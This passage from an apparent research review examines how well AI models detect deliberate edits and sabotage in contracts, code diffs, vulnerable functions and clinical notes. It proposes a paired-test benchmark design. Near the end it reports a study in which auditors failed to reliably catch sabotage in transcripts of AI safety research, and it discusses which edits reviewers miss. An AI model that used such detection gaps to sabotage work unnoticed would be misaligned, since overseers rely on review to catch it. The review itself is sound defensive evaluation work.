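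The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge of the project, other files or running the code. The change from "and" to "or" in the payroll system is visible in the diff, as long as the reviewer knows who should have access. A bug caused by a changed default setting may not be, because the setting's effect can depend on code in another file. Agents also did worse on larger changes and on those that mixed program code with tests and settings, so a single altered word would be easier to hide among a few hundred lines of legitimate changes.

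In two large private code collections, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. In some failures, agents relied on a misleading comment or description of the change instead of checking the code, which resembled GPT-4's faulty summaries.

Yang and colleagues measured only recall. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers did not judge those unrelated to the known bug. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), another benchmark based on real code review, reports both recall and precision for somewhat older models. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 56% and a precision of 62%, and Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 63% and a precision of 58%. A programmer using either model would have to dismiss roughly two reports in five.

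### Telling a vulnerable function from its repaired twin

Without a diff, the reviewer has to judge whether code is sound from a single version. Security researchers test this by pairing a real function that has a known vulnerability with the version programmers later fixed. The model sees the two separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on pairs from six collections. Each model got both answers right on between 6% and 25% of the pairs in each collection. The table shows results for four of the models on the largest collection, 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions.

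| Model | Both correct | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 because it flagged nearly everything, but it got both answers right less than half as often as Grok did.

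Random guessing would get both answers right in 25% of pairs, about as often as Grok did and more often than the other three. But it would also get both wrong in 25%, while Opus did so in only 1.9%. So when Opus gave different answers for the two functions, it was right about nine times in ten. Its main problem was that it gave the same answer for both in 80% of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk found this tendency in nearly all of the 68 models they tested, including 61 open ones. They conclude that the models base their answers on the text the two functions share, which is almost all of it.

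The models may contain better information than their answers suggest. For six small open models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model as it read each function. On pairs of similar length, the classifier rated the vulnerable function more suspicious than its twin in 78% of cases. The models' own verdicts did so in 50% to 57% of cases, counting ties as half. A classifier that only counted words and symbols reached 64%, so part of the signal is superficial. Cichoń and Dmitruk also note that the signal follows the code that a repair adds. Embeddings of reversed sentences similarly contained usable information that the final score mostly hid.

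Access to the rest of the program helps. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) had one agent search a project and list statements that an attacker might exploit. A second agent looked for evidence to confirm or reject each one. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system correctly classified both the faulty and the repaired function in 42.0% of 200 pairs from PrimeVul, a widely used collection. The best earlier method scored 33.8% on the full set. False alarms were still common. The system reported a confirmed fault in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions, depending on the model and settings. Some of those reports could be right, since repairing one fault doesn't remove any others.

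These pairs test reversing edits only indirectly. In 113 of the 200 pairs, the repair left every exploitable statement unchanged and typically added a check before it. The vulnerable version is therefore often missing code rather than containing wrong code, and models are known to be poor at noticing omissions. They might do better with a check that is present but reversed, such as `age < 18` where the program needs `age >= 18`.

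Results on pairs also vary more between studies than differences between the models can explain. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that four open models told fewer than 6% of pairs apart. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got both answers right in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs. No other study comes close, even with much newer models, so that figure deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

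### Running the code to check a suspicion

A claim about code is often easier to settle than one about a contract. If a model reports that the payroll system admits outsiders who have the password, a programmer can call the function with an outsider's details and the correct password, and see the result in seconds. A false alarm about a contract can take a lawyer an hour to dismiss, and two lawyers may still disagree.

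Researchers who use AI to repair vulnerabilities already work this way. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program compiles the repaired code, checks that it still does its job, and repeats the attack that exposed the fault to confirm that the attack no longer works. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) uses vulnerabilities that came with tests that fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. Such a test is strong evidence that two versions differ in the way somebody claims.

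A reviewer who has the original program can run both versions on the same inputs and look for a difference without knowing the right answer. The payroll check has only four possible inputs, so a program can try them all and prove that the edit changes the output. Most software has far too many possible inputs for that, so the reviewer has to choose which to try. A model can help by suggesting an input on which the two versions should differ, and testing a wrong suggestion takes almost no effort. Agents may need to be told explicitly to run such tests. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching.

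Type checking, which checks that each piece of data is the expected kind, catches some edits before the program runs. If a payment function takes a buyer and then a seller, and the program gives them different types, a type checker will reject a call that swaps them. But it will accept "or" in place of "and", because both produce a true-or-false value. It will also accept `require_login = False` in place of `require_login = True`.

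Without the original, a programmer can run the altered code to see what it does, but needs a rule from somewhere other than the altered line, such as "only staff with a password may enter", to know what it should do. If a model writes the tests by reading the altered code, it may treat letting in outsiders with the password as correct and write a test that enforces the mistake. Clause 7 of the supply contract has the same problem, because nothing in the document shows that the refund was once compulsory.

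Code can also pass its tests and still contain a fault. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) points out that a repair can pass all the available functional tests and leave the security fault in place, since those tests mostly check that the program works for ordinary users. In multi-threaded programs, a fault may appear only when two tasks run in a particular order, so the same test can pass many times before it fails.

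Faulty machine-learning code often runs normally and just produces a worse model. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant faults in 22 machine-learning projects, often with a comment that made the edit look reasonable. Other models then tried to find and repair the faults without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95% of the projects when each had one fault, 14% when each had ten, and 9% when each had 23 to 60. Because the task made clear that something was wrong, these figures don't show how often the models would notice a fault unprompted.

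All the models repaired fewer of the faults that left the program's own test score intact. One such fault shifted the program's labels by one position. The program still scored 0.953 on the data it used to check itself, but only 0.017 on the hidden data the researchers used for grading. An agent that looked only at the program's own score would have no reason to keep searching for a fault.

A recovered score doesn't prove that the repair is complete. In the projects with ten faults, Opus 5.5 restored performance to 92% of the original level on average but left at least one fault in most projects. Wu and colleagues found the remaining faults only because they had a list of the planted ones and checked each. A reviewer of real code has no such list, but can test each suspicious line separately instead of relying on one overall score.

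## How should a test of this ability be designed?

A good test shows the reviewer the altered and unaltered versions of a document separately, and gives credit only if the reviewer flags the first and clears the second. An August 2026 study of medical notes found that scoring each document by itself can rank the worst reviewers highest. A good test also needs harmless edits for comparison, experts who confirm what each edit changed, and a prompt that doesn't reveal that something is wrong.

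### Scoring pairs instead of single documents

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 models whether clinical notes contained a medical error. The notes formed 680 pairs and came from four existing test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The notes in each pair described the same case and differed in one sentence, which might name the wrong diagnosis, treatment or bacterium. The models judged each note separately. All 15 were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which a hospital can run on its own computers, so the results don't show what the leading commercial models can do.

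Many of the models looked moderately good by F1, with scores of up to 0.80. Zhang and Beheshti then calculated the both-correct rate, which is the share of pairs in which a model flags the altered note and clears the unaltered one. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that across the four test sets. The table shows the two exceptions and five of the others.

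| Model | Altered notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 79.0% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% |

On the larger English test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. A hospital that chose a model by F1 would have picked one that could hardly tell the notes apart. The CLAUSE scores were misleading for the same reason. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured the problem on pairs of code functions. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions (0.86) and hardly at all with the both-correct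 rate (0.16).

Zhang and Beheshti also tested one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on the larger English set. Its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. This result comes from one older model on one test set, but it suggests that the low rates aren't inevitable.

### Why constant answers score badly

A reviewer can only get a pair right by flagging the altered document, so the both-correct rate can't be higher than recall, also called sensitivity. The reviewer must clear the unaltered document too, so the rate can't be higher than the share of unaltered documents cleared, called specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Therefore

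both-correct rate ≤ the smaller of sensitivity and specificity.

On a balanced test, a reviewer who always answers "altered" gets an F1 of 0.67 but has a specificity of 0, and so a both-correct rate of 0.

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 altered contracts and the 100 originals. Reviewer A flags 90 of the altered contracts and 70 of the originals. Reviewer B flags 60 and 20.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
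|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Both-correct rate, if errors are independent | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Possible range of the both-correct rate | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

A has a slightly higher F1 score than B. If the reviewer's errors on the two versions are independent, the both-correct rate is sensitivity times specificity. That is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 for A and 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for B. B's rate is higher even if the errors are related, because A's can only be between 0.20 and 0.30, and B's between 0.40 and 0.60.

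In practice, errors within a pair are usually related. Zhang and Beheshti found that models got both notes right only 0.73 times as often, on average, as they would if the errors were independent, and the rate fell short in all 60 combinations of model and test set. This is probably because the two notes, like the pairs of functions, share nearly all their text. A test therefore has to count correct pairs directly instead of estimating them from recall and false alarms.

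### What the 25% level means

A model could have some ability to tell the versions apart and still have a both-correct rate below 25% because it flags too many or too few documents. A reviewer who ignores the text and flags half of all documents at random would get both right in 25% of pairs, but one who flags 90% at random would do so in only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of pairs.

Cichoń and Dmitruk score each model by subtracting the share of pairs with both answers wrong from the share with both right. A reviewer who ignores the text gets both wrong as often as both right, so their score is zero on average however often they flag. In tests on code, the small model Qwen3 8B got both answers right more often than Claude Opus 4.8, in 20.7% of pairs compared with 17.7%. But Qwen also got both wrong in 11.2% of pairs and Opus in only 1.9%, so Opus scored higher, 15.8 points to 9.5. For 37 of the 68 models,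 the score was too small to distinguish from zero.

This difference equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, because when a model flags both versions of a pair, both rates rise equally. On the medical notes, the difference is about 21 points for Qwen 3 32B and 1 point for Gemma 3 4B. Both models make many mistakes, but only Gemma is close to guessing without reading the notes.

### Separating ability from readiness to flag

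Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers another way to separate ability from response bias. It assumes that a reviewer finds each document suspicious to some degree and flags those above a threshold. The suspicion levels of unaltered documents form one bell curve, and those of altered documents form a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

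d′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For reviewer A, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. For reviewer B, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms but leaves d′ the same. With a threshold low enough to flag 90% of altered contracts, as A does, B would flag about 57% of the unaltered ones, compared with A's 70%. So B is better at telling altered contracts from unaltered ones, and A has higher recall because it flags more contracts of both kinds.

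The both-correct rate depends on the threshold. With a neutral threshold, A's recall and specificity would both be about 0.65, and its both-correct rate would rise from 0.27 to 0.42. A test should report the both-correct rate, which describes how well a model works as currently set up, and d′, which indicates whether a different prompt or threshold could help.

Language models fit this theory fairly well. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while their ability to tell the texts apart stayed about the same. In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text under both prompts.

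d′ becomes unreliable when recall or the false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 1. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), recall was so near 100% throughout that differences in d′ reflected only the false-alarm rates. A test needs edits of varied difficulty so that good models don't all get top scores. Researchers can also ask models for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, then compare the models at many thresholds.

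### Where the idea comes from

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made testing on closely matched pairs widely known in language research. Gardner and colleagues were concerned that models could pass many tests by using accidental patterns. In one large collection of inference problems, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in items where the second sentence followed from the first. A model could use those words to guess that the second sentence didn't follow, without comparing the two.

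To detect when models rely on accidental clues, Gardner and colleagues made small changes to existing test items that altered the correct answer. Most of the clues stay the same, so a model that relies on them will give the same answer to both versions. The original item and its variants form a contrast set, and a model gets credit only if it answers every item in the set correctly. The both-correct rate applies this rule to sets of two. The researchers built contrast sets for ten tests, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items.

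They recommend that experts write the changes and that items not be selected based on whether a particular model gets them wrong, since that would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. FLAWS, the benchmark of errors in research papers, selected items this way.

Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes has handled the changes in the test but might still fail on others.

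### Harmless edits as controls

If a model flags a contract after someone changes "must" to "may", it might have understood the change, or it might react to almost any change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can confuse the two. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. This could be mistaken for gender bias, but the model changed its answer almost as often (14.1%) when they only reworded one sentence.

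The harmless edit has to be about the same size as the edit that reverses the meaning. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues increased the share of text they reworded in descriptions of patients from 5% to 60%, and the share of answers that changed on one question about treatment rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word reversal with a fully reworded clause would therefore make the model look less sensitive to the reversal than it is.

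A test should include a harmless edit as a control, because repeating the same prompt isn't an adequate substitute. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repeating the original prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with harmless rewording.

For contracts, each test item could have three versions:

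| Version | Clause | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The insurer must pay the claim within thirty days. | Clear |
| Harmless edit | The insurer must pay the claim within 30 days. | Clear |
| Reversing edit | The insurer may pay the claim within thirty days. | Flag |

Suppose a model flags 20% of the originals, 35% of the harmless edits and 40% of the reversing edits. Harmless edits account for 15 points of the 20-point increase, so most of it is a reaction to editing in general. If the test had left out the harmless edits, the whole increase would have looked like detection of reversals. If a test gives credit only when all three answers are correct, tossing a coin would score 12.5% on average.

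LEXFLIP lacks a control group of harmless edits, and Baral recommends adding one. Lawyers would have to check those edits too. Yang and colleagues warn that rewording can slightly change the meaning of medical text, and the same applies to contracts, where replacing "promptly" with "immediately" could shorten a deadline.

### Making sure the unaltered documents are clean

False-alarm rates are reliable only if the unaltered documents are free of the problems the model is asked to find. Real documents often contain such problems, as GPT-5's unplanned discoveries in financial reports showed. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and the averages were about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The researchers corrected the notes before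 using them as the clean versions.

A test that uses contracts needs the same preparation. Lawyers, with help from several models, could look for conflicts already in each contract. They could then either fix the conflicts or list them, so that a reviewer who reports one isn't marked wrong.

The planted edits also need checking. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. Someone who deletes an exception from a contract could similarly overlook a schedule that repeats it.

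### Removing accidental clues

A grammar check can remove awkward edits, as in LEXFLIP. Baral's check flagged none of the 400 original sentences. But grammar is only one possible clue that a text was edited. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, but not the words themselves. The classifier still separated human from AI text in existing benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.83 to nearly 1.00.

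Anyone building a contract test could train a similar classifier on the altered and unaltered versions. If the classifier does better than chance on contracts left out of its training data, the edits have left a pattern that a language model could also use.

A test should include edits in both directions, such as adding "not" as well as deleting it. Deleting "not" always shortens a contract, so length can be a clue, and one that is easy to overlook. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's code pairs, the repaired function was longer than the vulnerable one 87.5% of the time, so a program could usually tell them apart by counting characters. If all the negation edits are deletions and all the modal edits turn "must" into "may", a model that simply flags permissions will also look skilled.

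### Template edits and natural ones

Templates such as "replace *must* with *may*" produce many edits with little effort and make it easy to compare different kinds of edits. But developers can tune a model to a few templates, so Baral presents LEXFLIP as a minimum check rather than a benchmark to optimise for.

Natural edits are more varied than template edits. In contracts, they could come from negotiated drafts, published amendments and drafting mistakes that the parties later corrected, and in code, from real bugs. Natural edits take longer to collect, and some will be in a model's training data. A test should include both types and report the results separately, since a model that does well only on template edits has probably learned the templates.

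### Confirming that the meaning changed

Some errors planted for a test turn out not to be errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the researchers checked 40 errors they had planted in scientific papers and judged that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. A perfect reviewer could have lost credit for not flagging the 7 that weren't clearly errors.

For contracts, two lawyers could read each version separately, without knowing which is the original, and write down what each party can demand or refuse. An item would stay in the test only if both lawyers' answers change with the reversing edit and stay the same with the harmless one. This would exclude cases like the missing comma in the Maine overtime law, where judges disagreed about the meaning.

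Code labels also need checking. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2023 study by Croft and colleagues that found 20% to 71% of the labels in vulnerability collections were inaccurate. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) requires that the change between a pair of functions really fix a vulnerability and that a reader be able to understand the fix from that function alone. If the fault depends on code in another file, a model that sees only one function lacks the information it needs to find it.

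### Scoring the location and the explanation

A correct "yes" can be a lucky guess, so a reviewer should also say where the problem is. But location isn't enough by itself. Zhang and Beheshti had models quote the text they thought was wrong, then looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the larger English test set, the quotation from the altered note matched the altered sentence 69% of the time, compared with about 13% for a sentence picked at random. On average, in 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes and called both versions wrong.

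The models could therefore often find the altered sentence without being able to tell whether it was wrong. This may be partly because the altered sentence often states the diagnosis or treatment, where anyone looking for a medical error would start. Similarly, a model might object to a contract's payment clause whether it contains "must" or "may". A test that measured location using only altered contracts would count this as a success.

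Explanations can reveal such cases. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often classify vulnerable code correctly for the wrong reasons. LLM judges missed 87% of the reasoning flaws that the researchers' more mechanical checks found, so asking another model whether an explanation sounds right is a weak test. A better test would require the tested model to give specific facts that a program or person can compare with an answer key. For the insurance clause, these could be the clause number, the party that loses a right, and what that party can no longer demand.

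A test should count false reports separately. In one of the scores Pinzger and colleagues use, a system gets full credit for a vulnerable function if it correctly explains a single fault, even if it also reports faults that don't exist. They therefore publish a second score that penalises every false report. Without such a penalty, a model could list twenty suspicious clauses in each contract and get full credit whenever one was right.

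The location score should give credit for any quotation from the correct clause. The test on Russian laws showed that requiring an exact match can fail a useful answer because of one extra word.

### Length and position

Models generally find fewer errors as documents get longer, but results differ on where in a document errors are hardest to find. A study by He and colleagues found that models were best at detecting errors near the end of financial documents and worst in the middle. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4o also did worst in the middle, but a different type of model did better the closer the error was to the end. In Kensho's test on long documents, evidence near the end was harder to use. A test with most of its edits in one place could therefore unintentionally favour some models. Placing the same edit at the beginning, middle and end of contracts of different lengths would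 avoid this and show whether a model is safe to use on a sixty-page agreement.

### Prompts that don't announce an error

A prompt can change how many errors a model reports without helping it find them. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages by learners of English, along with an error count for each that was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. Switching between the high and low counts changed the number of grammatical errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7 on average for the four GPT and Claude models, but barely affected the two Gemini models. In one passage, GPT-4o reported a single real error when given no count. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five false ones, including spaces before punctuation marks.

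When the prompt gave the correct number of errors, an F1 score based only on the count rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. Saying only that the text contained errors had little effect. It raised the count by about half an error per passage for two of the models and made no clear difference for the rest. But every passage contained at least three errors, so Yang didn't measure how often that statement would cause false alarms on clean text.

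Warning models against false alarms can also change the results. Zhang and Beheshti tried a prompt that told models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was unclear. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models went from flagging at least 60% of notes to flagging fewer than 40%. Yet at least 13 of the 15 had both-correct rates below 25% with either prompt, so the warning mainly changed the models' threshold for flagging a note.

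A realistic prompt for contracts would be "Review this agreement for the customer and list anything to resolve before signing." Almost any review will list something, so the test should count a contract as flagged only if the model objects to the edited clause, and count its other objections separately. A second prompt could ask whether anyone has altered the document. Comparing results from the two prompts would show how much a model depends on being told to look for alterations.

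### Running the test

Results from a single prompt can mislead. On the smaller English set of medical notes, Llama 3.1 70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across two prompts and two ways of generating answers. A low token limit can also make a model appear to fail at the task. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but always gave one with a limit of 32,768.

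The test must also be large enough to give a precise result. If the both-correct rate is near 50%, the result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way with 100 pairs, and by about 5 with 400. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so researchers would learn much less from a hundred edits to the same contract than from one edit to each of a hundred contracts.

A test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered documents can't predict precision in ordinary work, where tampering is much rarer. Thresholds set on the test may not work there either. When Fox and colleagues applied their methods to real notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds from their benchmark worked as before. A law firm would have to set its own threshold using contracts like those it normally handles.

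### A specification for contracts and code diffs

The contract test below covers review with and without a trusted original. In the code test, the reviewer always sees a diff, so the control is a diff that makes a real change to a program but does not add the planted fault.

**Contracts**

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Documents | At least 400 real contracts of different types and lengths, which lawyers have checked for existing conflicts |
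| Versions | The original, a harmless edit and a reversing edit of the same size, each shown separately |
| Edits | Templates and natural edits, in both directions, covering negation, modal verbs, quantifiers, parties, "and"/"or", time order, amounts and exceptions |
| Confirmation | Two lawyers state separately what each version lets the parties demand or refuse, and agree |
| Accidental clues | A grammar check, and a simple classifier that can't identify altered versions from surface features |
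| Position | Beginning, middle and end |
| Conditions | With the trusted original and without it; without it, separate results for edits that conflict with other text and edits that don't |
| Prompt | At least two ordinary review requests that don't mention an error, and one direct question for comparison |
| Credit | The model identifies the reversed clause and the right or duty that changed, and doesn't object to that clause in the other two versions |
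| Results | Both-correct rate, rate for all three versions, both-wrong rate, recall, false alarms on each control, d′, other objections per contract, and margins of error |

**Code diffs**

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Changes | At least 400 real changes from many projects, ranging from a few lines to several hundred |
| Versions | The real change alone, the same change with a harmless edit, and the same change with a reversing edit |
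| Edits | Mutations, and real bugs in the direction that introduced them, so that nobody tests a model on the repair by mistake |
| Confirmation | A hidden test passes on the first two versions and fails on the third, and a programmer confirms that the failure is a fault |
| Accidental clues | Edits that add, remove and replace code, with no tell-tale comments or differences in length |
| Position | Different files and different places within a file, among related and unrelated changes |
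| Conditions | The diff alone, and the diff with access to the project and the ability to run code; separate results for faults visible in the diff |
| Prompt | An ordinary request for code review that doesn't mention a bug |
| Credit | The model identifies the faulty line and gives an input that produces the wrong result, and doesn't report that fault in the other two versions |
| Results | The same measures as for contracts, with false reports counted per change |

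## How far can AI review be relied on against deliberate sabotage?

AI review can find some deliberate edits, but neither a clean result nor a flag proves whether someone altered a document. Recall on a benchmark is a poor guide to how many of a saboteur's edits the AI will catch, and when sabotage is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms. An exact comparison with a protected original is still the most dependable defence. AI is more useful for judging the differences this comparison finds.

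### Chosen edits and sampled edits

A model's recall on a benchmark is an average over the edits its designers included. Suppose a test has ten equally common kinds of edit, and a model finds 95% of the edits in nine kinds but only 45% in the tenth. Its recall on the test is 90%, but it would be 45% against a saboteur who makes only the tenth kind of edit.

Real AI reviewers are uneven in this way. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, did best, finding 70.6% of the errors. It found 82.2% of general errors, such as contradictions between sections, but only 46.7% of errors in how a paper described the work it cited. The three strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors,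 and nearly every system found more of the blatant ones. A benchmark score that combines all three levels of severity therefore includes credit for catching blatant errors, which a saboteur has no reason to plant.

Some tests also leave out edits that look like ordinary slips. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one language model wrote the errors and another discarded those that were indistinguishable from typos. This makes sense for scientific reviewing, where typos matter little, but in a contract or a program an apparent typo can reverse the meaning and let a saboteur claim it was an accident. The researchers also warn that the scores may be too high, because language models may be best at noticing the kind of errors that language models write.

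*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested sabotage detection directly and found that neither people nor AI models could reliably tell sabotaged research from honest research. They also seemed to identify less of the sabotage when the saboteur chose where to act.

Anyone choosing a review tool should therefore look at its recall on the kind of edit it misses most often, rather than its average recall, though even that figure covers only the kinds of edit that were tested.

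### Why most flags are false when sabotage is rare

Suppose a company has 10,000 documents, and somebody has sabotaged 10 of them. A reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 9 of the 10 altered documents. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flags are correct, a precision of about 1.8%.

In general, if a share *b* of the documents is altered,

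precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*)).

On a test where half the documents are altered, the same reviewer would have a precision of 95%, because for each altered document there is only one clean document it could wrongly flag, instead of 999.

Better recall barely helps. If the reviewer found all 10 altered documents, precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

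| False-alarm rate | Altered documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

The table keeps recall at 90%, which is optimistic, because a reviewer that flags fewer documents usually misses more of the altered ones. The rates that Fox and colleagues measured for omissions in medical notes are more realistic. At those rates, a reviewer that checks each fact separately (24.6% recall and 2.7% false alarms) would find two or three of the 10 altered documents and raise about 270 false alarms, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer that uses the single prompt (36.9% recall and 6.2% false alarms) would find three or four and raise about 620 false alarms, a precision of 0.6%.

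Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a model raises no false alarms on 400 clean contracts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would flag about 75 of the 9,990 clean documents. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean contracts with no false alarms.

A screening tool with a precision of 1.8% can still be worth using. It reduces the number of documents a person has to check from 10,000 to 509 and misses only one altered document. At ten minutes each, checking the 509 would take about 85 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single altered document could do.

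High precision in other settings is consistent with this arithmetic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes an AI checker reported in 60 published AI papers, a precision of 83.2%. The checker's recall on 90 planted mistakes was 60.0%. Precision was high because mistakes were common, with more than four confirmed per paper on average. If the checker had been looking for sabotage, all 263 confirmed mistakes would presumably have counted as false alarms.

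The term "false-positive rate" can hide the same problem. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of a reviewer's comments that are clearly wrong, which was only 2.8% for Skepthical on astrophysics papers. But Skepthical made 106 comments on 15 papers in which nobody had planted anything, or about seven per paper. A company that treated every comment as a possible sign of sabotage would investigate most of its documents.

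### AI editors that damage documents by accident

A reviewer can also correctly flag an error in a clause but misjudge its cause. People increasingly use language models to edit documents, and the models introduce errors of their own.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document. Each task has an instruction and its reverse. In one, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, or 20 edits, and used a program to compare the result with the starting document. The program scored content instead of exact wording, so changing "200g" of butter to "0.2kg" did not lower the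 score, but changing it to "800g" did.

The table shows the three best of the 19 models, all of which now have successors. A score of 100 means the content is intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three lost about 25% on average, compared with an average of about 50% across all 19 models. For every model, at least 80% of the loss came from rounds in which the score fell by 10 points or more, while many other rounds left the document nearly perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to spot because the document still looks complete.

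Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, although Laban and colleagues tried only a basic set-up. Python code was the exception, which 17 of the 19 models preserved without loss.

The test is harsher than most office work because its tasks reorganise whole documents and nobody checks the result between edits. The scores also depend on how Laban and colleagues weighted each part of a document, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. They did not count reversals, so their results don't show how often an AI editor turns a "must" into a "may".

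Still, accidental damage makes it harder to tell whether an edit was deliberate. Suppose AI editors have accidentally reversed a clause in 50 of the company's 10,000 documents, and somebody has sabotaged another 10. A perfect reviewer would find all 60, but only one in six would be sabotage, and the wording alone might not show which ones.

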